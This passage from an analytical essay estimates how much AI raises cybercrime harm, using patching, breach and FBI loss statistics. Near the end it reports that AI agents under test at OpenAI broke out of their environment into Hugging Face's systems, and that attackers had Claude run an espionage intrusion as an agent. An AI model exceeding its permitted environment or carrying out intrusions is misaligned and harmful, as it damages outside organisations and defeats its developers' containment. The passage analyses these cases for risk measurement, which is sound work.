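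Even so, a much smaller fall would matter. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days to turn a disclosed flaw into an attack. A firm that installed fixes after 14 days was never exposed, and one that took 60 days was exposed for 40. If attackers now need 1.5 days, the slower firm is exposed for 58.5 days, and the faster firm is exposed for 12.5 because installing fixes after 14 days is no longer soon enough to prevent exposure.

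This supports Murphy and Stone's argument that firms with weak security can't become safe just by copying today's better firms. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days".

Writing fixes faster would help less than installing them faster, because most of the avoidable delay is at the firms that use the software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, says software makers met its deadline, normally 90 days, for 96.9% of the flaws it reported.

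Defenders can also stop an attack by detecting it, but speed matters here too. Mathur quotes AISI as listing avoiding or outpacing a security team among the barriers a real attacker would still face. If defenders used to stop 50% of intrusions in time but stop only 20% of faster AI-run ones, the share that gets past them rises from 50% to 80%, an efficacy uplift of 1.6. If AI monitoring lets them stop 80%, that share falls to 20%. Zero Energy had no security team, so we can't tell from its results which case is closer to the truth.

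### Do defenders or weak firms have the better argument?

Defenders choose which software to run, can inspect all of it, and can watch every part of their own network. An attacker sees only fragments and must eventually do something visible, such as copying files out. Murphy and Stone accept this argument for the long run. They expect AI to reduce flaws in new code, keep track of forgotten machines, and eventually give defenders a decisive advantage in spotting intruders.

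Murphy and Stone object that many firms won't use these advantages soon. These firms, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", have old software, few security staff and slow procedures. Like Irregular, they expect cheaper attacks to end the protection that such firms got from the scarcity of skilled criminals. AI defences will arrive more slowly, because each firm has to fit them to its own unusual mixture of systems.

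Equifax, the American credit agency, shows how slow this can be even at a large company. In March 2017 it learned of a serious flaw in software it used and began installing the fix within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. Using AI to inventory its systems might well have found the application, but an audit years earlier had recommended a proper inventory and automatic patching, and the company hadn't put them in place.

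Official assessments mostly agree that the gap will widen. In May 2025, the NCSC warned of a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that don't. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* is more optimistic about how AI could help defenders, but only if organisations adopt it quickly. It acknowledges that the strongest results so far come from pilots and controlled tests, and that attackers could move faster than defenders during the transition.

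Defenders can use open-weight models too, which complicates the argument. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that defences against one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, SaferAI's director, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can.

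Hugging Face has unusual expertise in AI, so it doesn't represent hospitals well. But some of Murphy and Stone's evidence is getting old. They wrote in 2025 that AI struggled much more with rewriting old code than with writing new code, and newer models may have made it cheaper to replace old systems. Weak firms also benefit when suppliers update their software automatically. The case for defenders is therefore strongest for firms whose suppliers maintain their software, and weakest for those that run old systems themselves.

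### When attacks double

Suppose each of 10,000 firms faces one serious attempted attack a year. One firm in five is exposed, meaning it has a weakness that the attackers can use. Half of the attempts against exposed firms succeed, at a cost of $100,000 each:

10,000 attempts × 20% exposed × 50% success × $100,000 = $100 million a year

AI then doubles the number of attempts, but also helps firms find and fix their weaknesses. Total harm stays the same if the exposed share falls to 10%. If it falls only to 15%, harm rises to $150 million, and if it falls to 8%, harm drops to $80 million. The general formula is:

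break-even share = old share ÷ (volume uplift × efficacy uplift × change in damage per success)

If AI also makes attempts against exposed firms 25% more likely to succeed, the break-even share is 8% instead of 10%.

Only improvements that AI causes should count in AI's favour. If better habits would have reduced the exposed share to 16% anyway, harm in the comparison world is $80 million, not $100 million. The exposed share with AI then has to fall to 8% for AI to have added no harm, even without the extra 25%.

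Now suppose that 8,000 of the firms are well defended and 2,000 are poorly defended. Attempts double for both groups, but the well-defended firms make much better use of AI:

| | Well defended | Poorly defended | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed before AI | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| Exposed with AI | 3% | 35% | 9.4% |
| Break-even share | 7.5% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected loss per firm before AI | $7,500 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
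| Expected loss per firm with AI | $3,000 | $35,000 | $9,400 |

Total harm falls by 6%, to $94 million, but the poorly defended firms' expected losses rise by 75%, even though fewer of them are exposed than before. Their share of the damage rises from 40% to about three-quarters. An analyst who looked only at the total would see a slight improvement for defenders and miss this shift.

Access to the best defensive models partly determines which firms end up in that column. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to have less access, because restricted programmes have favoured large companies. Even with access, a small firm may not be able to afford the staff and computing time. Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan these firms' networks without giving them direct access to the model. In the example, reducing the poorly defended group's exposed share from 35%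 to 20% would return its expected losses to their original level.

The calculation also assumes that attackers spread their attempts evenly. Murphy and Stone expect AI to help attackers identify vulnerable systems, which would let them concentrate on weaker firms. If half of the 20,000 attempts went to the 2,000 poorly defended firms, total harm would be $190 million instead of $94 million, with the same defences. That figure is probably too high, since a firm that has just lost $100,000 will usually try to fix the problem before the next attempt. But repairs can take a long time. Equifax had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security when it was breached.

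## Checking the estimate against real attacks and losses

An uplift estimate becomes testable once it predicts figures that somebody will later publish. SaferAI's ransomware model is specific enough to try. Its late-2025 estimate assumes that every crew uses AI fully, so this table adds an illustrative case in which only 30% of crews do:

| Per year | Without AI | 30% of crews use AI | Every crew uses AI |
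|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 2,174 | 2,580 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| Successful attacks | 128 | 175 | 284 |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 32% | 34% |

Nobody counts attacks by exactly this kind of crew, so an analyst has to apply the ratios to a broader count. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 3,611 ransomware complaints for 2025, up 14% after a 12% rise the year before. If complaints would have grown 13% in 2026 anyway, the baseline for that year is about 4,080. In the 30% case, successful attacks would be 37% above the baseline, or about 5,570 complaints. With full use, there would be about 9,050. The analyst could state now that a count below 4,800 would be evidence against both predictions.

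This assumes that AI had little effect in 2025, which is doubtful, and that victims keep reporting at the same rate. If the share of victims who file a complaint rose from 10% to 12%, complaints would rise by 20% even with no more attacks. Before the count arrives, the analyst should therefore also list the explanations they would accept for an unexpected result, such as a large police operation for a low count.

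Insurance claims have an advantage over complaints because insurers know how many customers could have claimed. Claims per policy reflect the number of attempts and their chance of success, while the average claim reflects the damage. Suppose an insurer with 10,000 policies receives 200 claims one year and 240 the next. The increase is about 1.9 standard errors (40 ÷ √440), so it could be chance. With 100,000 policies, the same 20% rise would be about six standard errors. But an insurer that starts rejecting badly defended firms will receive fewer claims even if attacks get worse, so the comparison should cover customers who held a policy in both years.

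### What the 2025 figures show

The latest annual reports are too old to test estimates for the newest models. The FBI figures end in December 2025, and the data in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools incident records from almost a hundred organisations, end in October 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The reports can only show whether AI from 2025 or earlier had a large effect.

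Reported losses to the FBI reached $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. That looks like a promising sign of AI until one checks the earlier years. Losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, when attackers had little useful AI, then by 21% in 2023 and 33% in 2024. The individual crimes differ much more than the total:

| Reported losses | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion |
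| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $406 million | $798 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | $19 million | $70 million | $216 million |
| Ransomware | $60 million | $12 million | $32 million |

Business email compromise, in which criminals trick people into sending payments to the wrong account, is the closest match to the scenario where SaferAI's model predicted the largest increase. Losses rose by 10% in 2025, to only 3% above their 2023 level. This is some evidence that AI hadn't yet multiplied the crime as a whole. It tests the model only indirectly, because the scenario covers only amateurs and late-2025 AI had little time to affect that year's losses.

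Phishing complaints fell by 36% in two years, but losses rose more than elevenfold, so the average loss per complaint went from $63 to about $1,130. More convincing AI-written messages could explain the increase, but so could a few very large cases or a change in which victims report. An analyst who counted only complaints would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

The reported ransomware losses are almost useless for checking the estimate. They fell by 79% and then more than doubled, while complaints rose steadily. The FBI says the figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and outside repair work, and that some victims report no amount. The average reported loss in 2025 was about $9,000 per complaint, compared with $815,000 per successful attack in SaferAI's baseline.

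The model predicts that AI makes ransomware victims slightly more likely to pay and raises the average payment, but Verizon found that 69% of victims didn't pay and that the median ransom fell from $150,000 to $139,875. The average could still have risen, because a few huge payments can raise it even as the median falls. If AI led crews to attack many more small firms, the median could also fall while total payments rose.

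### More break-ins through software flaws

In Verizon's data, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20%. Software flaws overtook stolen passwords as a way in for the first time in 19 editions. Confirmed breaches also nearly doubled, from 12,195 to over 22,000, according to SecurityWeek. Multiplying the shares by the totals would suggest that break-ins through flaws almost tripled.

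Verizon's figures aren't directly comparable from year to year, because it had added contributors and collected more data in bulk from public extortion campaigns. It also changed its categories. The share attributed to stolen passwords fell from 22% to 13%, but would have fallen only to 16% if Verizon hadn't started counting pretexting, deceiving the victim with a made-up story, as a separate way in.

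Other companies' records show no such turning point. According to ComplexDiscovery, exploitation has been the most common way in for six years running in the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated. Its share was 32% in the latest report, and IBM's figure was 40%.

Slower patching could also account for the rise. Verizon examined how organisations dealt with flaws in the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used. The median organisation had 16 of them to fix in 2025, up from 11, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, down from 38%. Very roughly, the number not fully fixed went from 6.8 per organisation (11 × 62%) to 11.8 (16 × 74%), a 74% increase, while the share of breaches that began with a flaw rose by 55%. AI may have helped attackers find some of the extra flaws, but the rise could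 have happened even if attackers got no better at using them.

Many of the exploited flaws are also old. Over a 12-month period, 991 catalogued flaws had detected attacks. Attackers exploited nearly half of them almost every day, and only 20% of this frequently attacked group dated from 2024 or 2025.

The catalogue alone is a poor measure of AI's effect because it records when a flaw was added, not how often attackers use it afterwards. A better test could build on Verizon's analysis of about 1,000 flaws over six years. It found that the chance of attackers returning to a flaw within the next 30 days roughly halves after 30 days without an attack, halves again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. One explanation is that attackers can maintain only so many exploits at once. If AI removes that limit, the chance should fall more slowly. An analyst could predict now that the first halving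 will take 60 days, and would be wrong if it still took 30.

### Averages that hide the effect

According to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's findings, attackers were exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the fix or public disclosure. This seems to limit how well the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack can show whether AI is helping attackers work out flaws from published fixes.

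The average time from fix to attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the fix. Suppose attackers exploit eight flaws ten days after the fix and two flaws 75 days before it. The average is minus seven days ((80 − 150) ÷ 10). If AI then halves the delay for the eight, the average falls to minus 11. It would fall just as far if attackers exploited the other two 20 days earlier without any AI. Analysts need to report the two groups separately, because only attacks that follow a fix can show whether AI is speeding up the use of published fixes.

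The time that intruders stay undetected is even harder to interpret. The median rose from 11 days to 14 in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Mandiant attributes the increase to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often in network equipment that lacks normal monitoring. AI could shorten this time by making attacks faster or lengthen it by making intruders harder to spot. Unless the analyst predicts the direction of the change for a specific type of attacker beforehand, almost any result could appear to confirm an AI effect.

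Success rates would be more informative, but calculating them requires knowing how many attempts failed. Companies that run simulated phishing campaigns can count those failures. In such simulations, Verizon found that the median success rate was 40% higher for voice calls and text messages than for email. A shift from email to phone calls could therefore make attackers more successful even if AI played no part.

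### Seeing AI use and inferring its effect

Evidence that an attacker used AI is different from evidence that AI changed the outcome. The 2025 data contain a fair amount of the former and very little of the latter:

| Source | What somebody observed | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned by Anthropic | What attackers asked Claude to do | Whether the attacks succeeded, or needed Claude |
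| FBI complaints that mention AI | Victims' accounts of the crime | Whether the criminal used AI, and whether it mattered |
| Verizon's breaches that began with a flaw | How the attacker got in | Whether AI found the flaw or sped up the attack |

The most direct observations come from the AI developer Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% used Claude to spread through a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

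Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample isn't representative even of banned accounts. It also excludes attackers who used other companies' models or whom Anthropic never caught. Their risk score describes how concerning the misuse is, and they warn that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

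Verizon reports that AI-assisted malware mostly did things that existing malware already did. The typical observation involved a technique with 55 known examples, and fewer than 2.5% involved a technique with one or none. This suggests most of these attackers had an alternative to AI. AI might still have saved them a lot of time, which would allow more attacks without new techniques. The Verizon report also includes some of Anthropic's data, so the two companies' findings shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

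News coverage can present an inference about AI as an observation. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release, mentions that AI-detected flaws are in the news and then says that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. That figure counts all such breaches, whether or not AI found the flaw, but CGTN (2026) reported that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had surpassed stolen credentials in data breaches. The press release also claims that AI has cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours, without giving a comparison with attackers who don't use AI.

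### Why a count of AI-enabled attacks isn't uplift

The FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time in 2025, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* explains that the count covers complaints that referenced AI, and that the bureau thinks it may be too low. The 4% doesn't measure AI's contribution, because some of these crimes would have happened anyway and the count misses others, since a victim may recognise a fake video but not an AI-written email.

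If AI multiplies the losses that a group of criminals causes by u, the share of their AI-enabled losses that is additional is:

additional share = 1 − 1 ÷ u

If u is 1.25, 20% of the losses are additional, or $179 million of the $893 million. If u is 2, half are. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many cases of a disease among smokers are due to smoking. They can estimate u by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers, but the FBI has no similar group of criminals who don't use AI to compare against.

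The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, almost twice the overall average of $20,699. Criminals may use AI more in investment fraud, which was already expensive, so the difference isn't good evidence that AI doubles the damage per successful attack. According to iTnews, investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and the average loss in investment fraud of all kinds was about $118,500.

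The count of AI-enabled attacks will also become less useful as AI spreads. If nearly all criminals eventually use AI for something, nearly every attack will be AI-enabled, even if total harm has risen by only 10%.

### How large an effect has to be

In Sophos's surveys, the average cost of recovering from ransomware was $1.82 million in 2023, $2.73 million in 2024 and $1.53 million in 2025. If AI raised the 2025 cost by 20%, the cost without AI would have been about $1.28 million, a fall of 53% from 2024 instead of 44%. Nobody could detect that effect from the 44% fall alone.

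The sample-size formula from the human trials gives a rough idea of how many years of data an analyst would need. The logarithms of the three averages have a standard deviation of about 0.30. For an 80% chance of detecting that AI has multiplied the cost by r, the number of yearly surveys needed both before and after AI is:

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.30² ÷ (ln r)²

| Effect of AI on the average cost | Years needed before and after |
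|---|---|
| 20% increase | 42 |
| 50% increase | 9 |
| 100% increase | 3 |

Three surveys are too few to estimate the variation well, and the formula assumes nothing else changes during the period. Still, the calculation shows why loss data could reveal a doubling within a few years but not a 20% rise. This series would also miss any increase in the number of attacks, because it measures only the cost to each victim.

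Finding no effect in such data is therefore weak evidence that the effect is small. The 20% rise that would add $100 billion to the global cost of cybercrime could happen without appearing clearly in any of these series.

### Comparisons that could isolate AI

One way to remove some of the noise is to compare crimes that AI can help with and crimes that it can't help with much. If a recession or a change in reporting affects both groups equally, subtracting one change from the other removes it:

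estimated effect = change in AI-exposed crimes − change in less exposed crimes

In the FBI data, the estimated effect of AI depends heavily on which crimes are compared. Complaints about government impersonation, where AI can imitate voices and write official-sounding messages, rose by 87% in 2025, while complaints about goods or payments that never arrived rose by 14%. This difference suggests that AI increased crime by 73 percentage points. But phishing complaints fell by 1% while card and cheque fraud rose by 46%, which suggests that AI reduced crime by 47 percentage points.

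An analyst who chose the pair after seeing the results could support almost any conclusion. The pairs should be chosen beforehand, preferably by people who haven't seen the new data. The two crimes in each pair should also have followed similar trends before AI. Government impersonation was already growing 24 points faster than non-delivery and non-payment in 2024.

Criminals who switch crimes can also distort the comparison. If a gang replaces 100 fake-shop scams with 100 AI-assisted impersonation scams, the difference between the two types grows by 200 even though the total stays the same.

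Records seized from criminal groups could allow a closer comparison. When police take over a ransomware operation's systems, they may find records of how many victims each affiliate had each month. Investigators could compare these counts for affiliates who started using AI and similar affiliates who hadn't yet, before and after the first group started. Ambitious affiliates might adopt AI first, so investigators should also check whether the adopters' victim counts were already rising.

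Lukosiute and colleagues propose looking for AI's effect in specific attacks instead of in total losses. They would choose a set of attacks that represents the main kinds of cybercrime, weighted by damage, and track signs of AI in each, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in the workforce of fraud operations. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then judge whether AI had raised the damage from a given crime by, say, 20%.

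This would use far more of the available evidence than a loss total does, but the signs are hard to interpret. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that AI could reduce the demand for trafficked scam workers by replacing them, or increase it by making each worker more profitable. A smaller workforce could mean that AI has taken over the work or that police have closed the compounds. The panel would also depend on expert judgment, as SaferAI's estimates do. If its members had to make testable predictions each year, the results would show whose judgment deserves more weight.

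### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude as an agent. Guru and colleagues say the attackers broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude carried out many stages itself, from researching targets to stealing data, and made decisions along the way. It also sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, which Lukosiute and colleagues give as an example of how AI might increase the damage from each break-in.

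The case establishes that attackers could get an AI system to do this work against real organisations, which no laboratory test could show. It also exposes a gap in the ATT&CK catalogue, the standard description of attacks. Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, but the campaign used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues conclude that the campaign differed in how the attackers had Claude link the stages together, and the catalogue has no entry for that.

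The case doesn't show how many of the victims would have escaped without AI, because the attack records would look the same whether AI added several victims or none. Suppose a group uses AI in a similar campaign to attack 20 organisations and breaks into four. A well-staffed group might have attacked all 20 by hand and broken into the same number, in which case AI saved labour but added no victims. A smaller group might have managed only five attempts and one success, so AI added three victims. If the group would not have attacked anyone without AI, then AI added all four.

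We could narrow this down if we knew how many targets the same group attacked in earlier campaigns, how many people it employed, and what its members did with the time they saved. The group used existing open-source security tools, so part of its success would have been possible without Claude. Anthropic has records of what Claude did, but they probably don't contain much about the group's staffing or its other operations.

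A single case is also weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Anthropic reported this one because it was unusual, so it can't be treated as typical of the hundreds of accounts the company banned. It is more useful for setting the upper end of a range than for choosing the most likely value.

### An attack without a human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. No human attacker chose the target, so the number of attackers in the formula for expected harm is zero. This makes the expected harm zero, even though the break-in happened.

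Counting each agent as a separate attacker can overstate the chance of a break-in, because agents that run on the same model have similar abilities and make similar mistakes. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of breaking in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 1%. Treating OpenAI as the attacker doesn't work either. The company didn't intend to attack Hugging Face, so the usual questions about what an attacker hopes to gain and fears losing have no useful answer.

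This kind of risk needs its own formula:

expected annual harm = test runs × chance that agents leave the test × chance that they then break into an outside system × damage per break-in

For illustration, if each of 10,000 runs a year had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the test and then a 10% chance of breaking in, and each break-in caused $5 million in damage, the expected harm would be $5 million a year. Better containment or fewer tests with dangerous capabilities switched on would reduce this figure, but vetting customers or banning criminals' accounts would not.

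The baseline also differs. Without AI agents, this harm would be close to zero, apart from the occasional human security tester who attacks the wrong system. Nearly all of it is therefore marginal risk, which an analyst should report as an amount, not a ratio.

A police report or an insurance claim could record the break-in like any other. If an analyst counted it as evidence of criminal uplift, the estimate for criminals would be too high, but leaving it out would omit harm that AI caused, so it should have a separate line in the total. The incident is relevant to efficacy because it shows that agents can get into a real company's systems, but analysts can't calculate a success rate from one success without a count of failures. Developers could supply that count by publishing how many test runs they carry out and how often agents leave the permitted environment, even when nobody is harmed.
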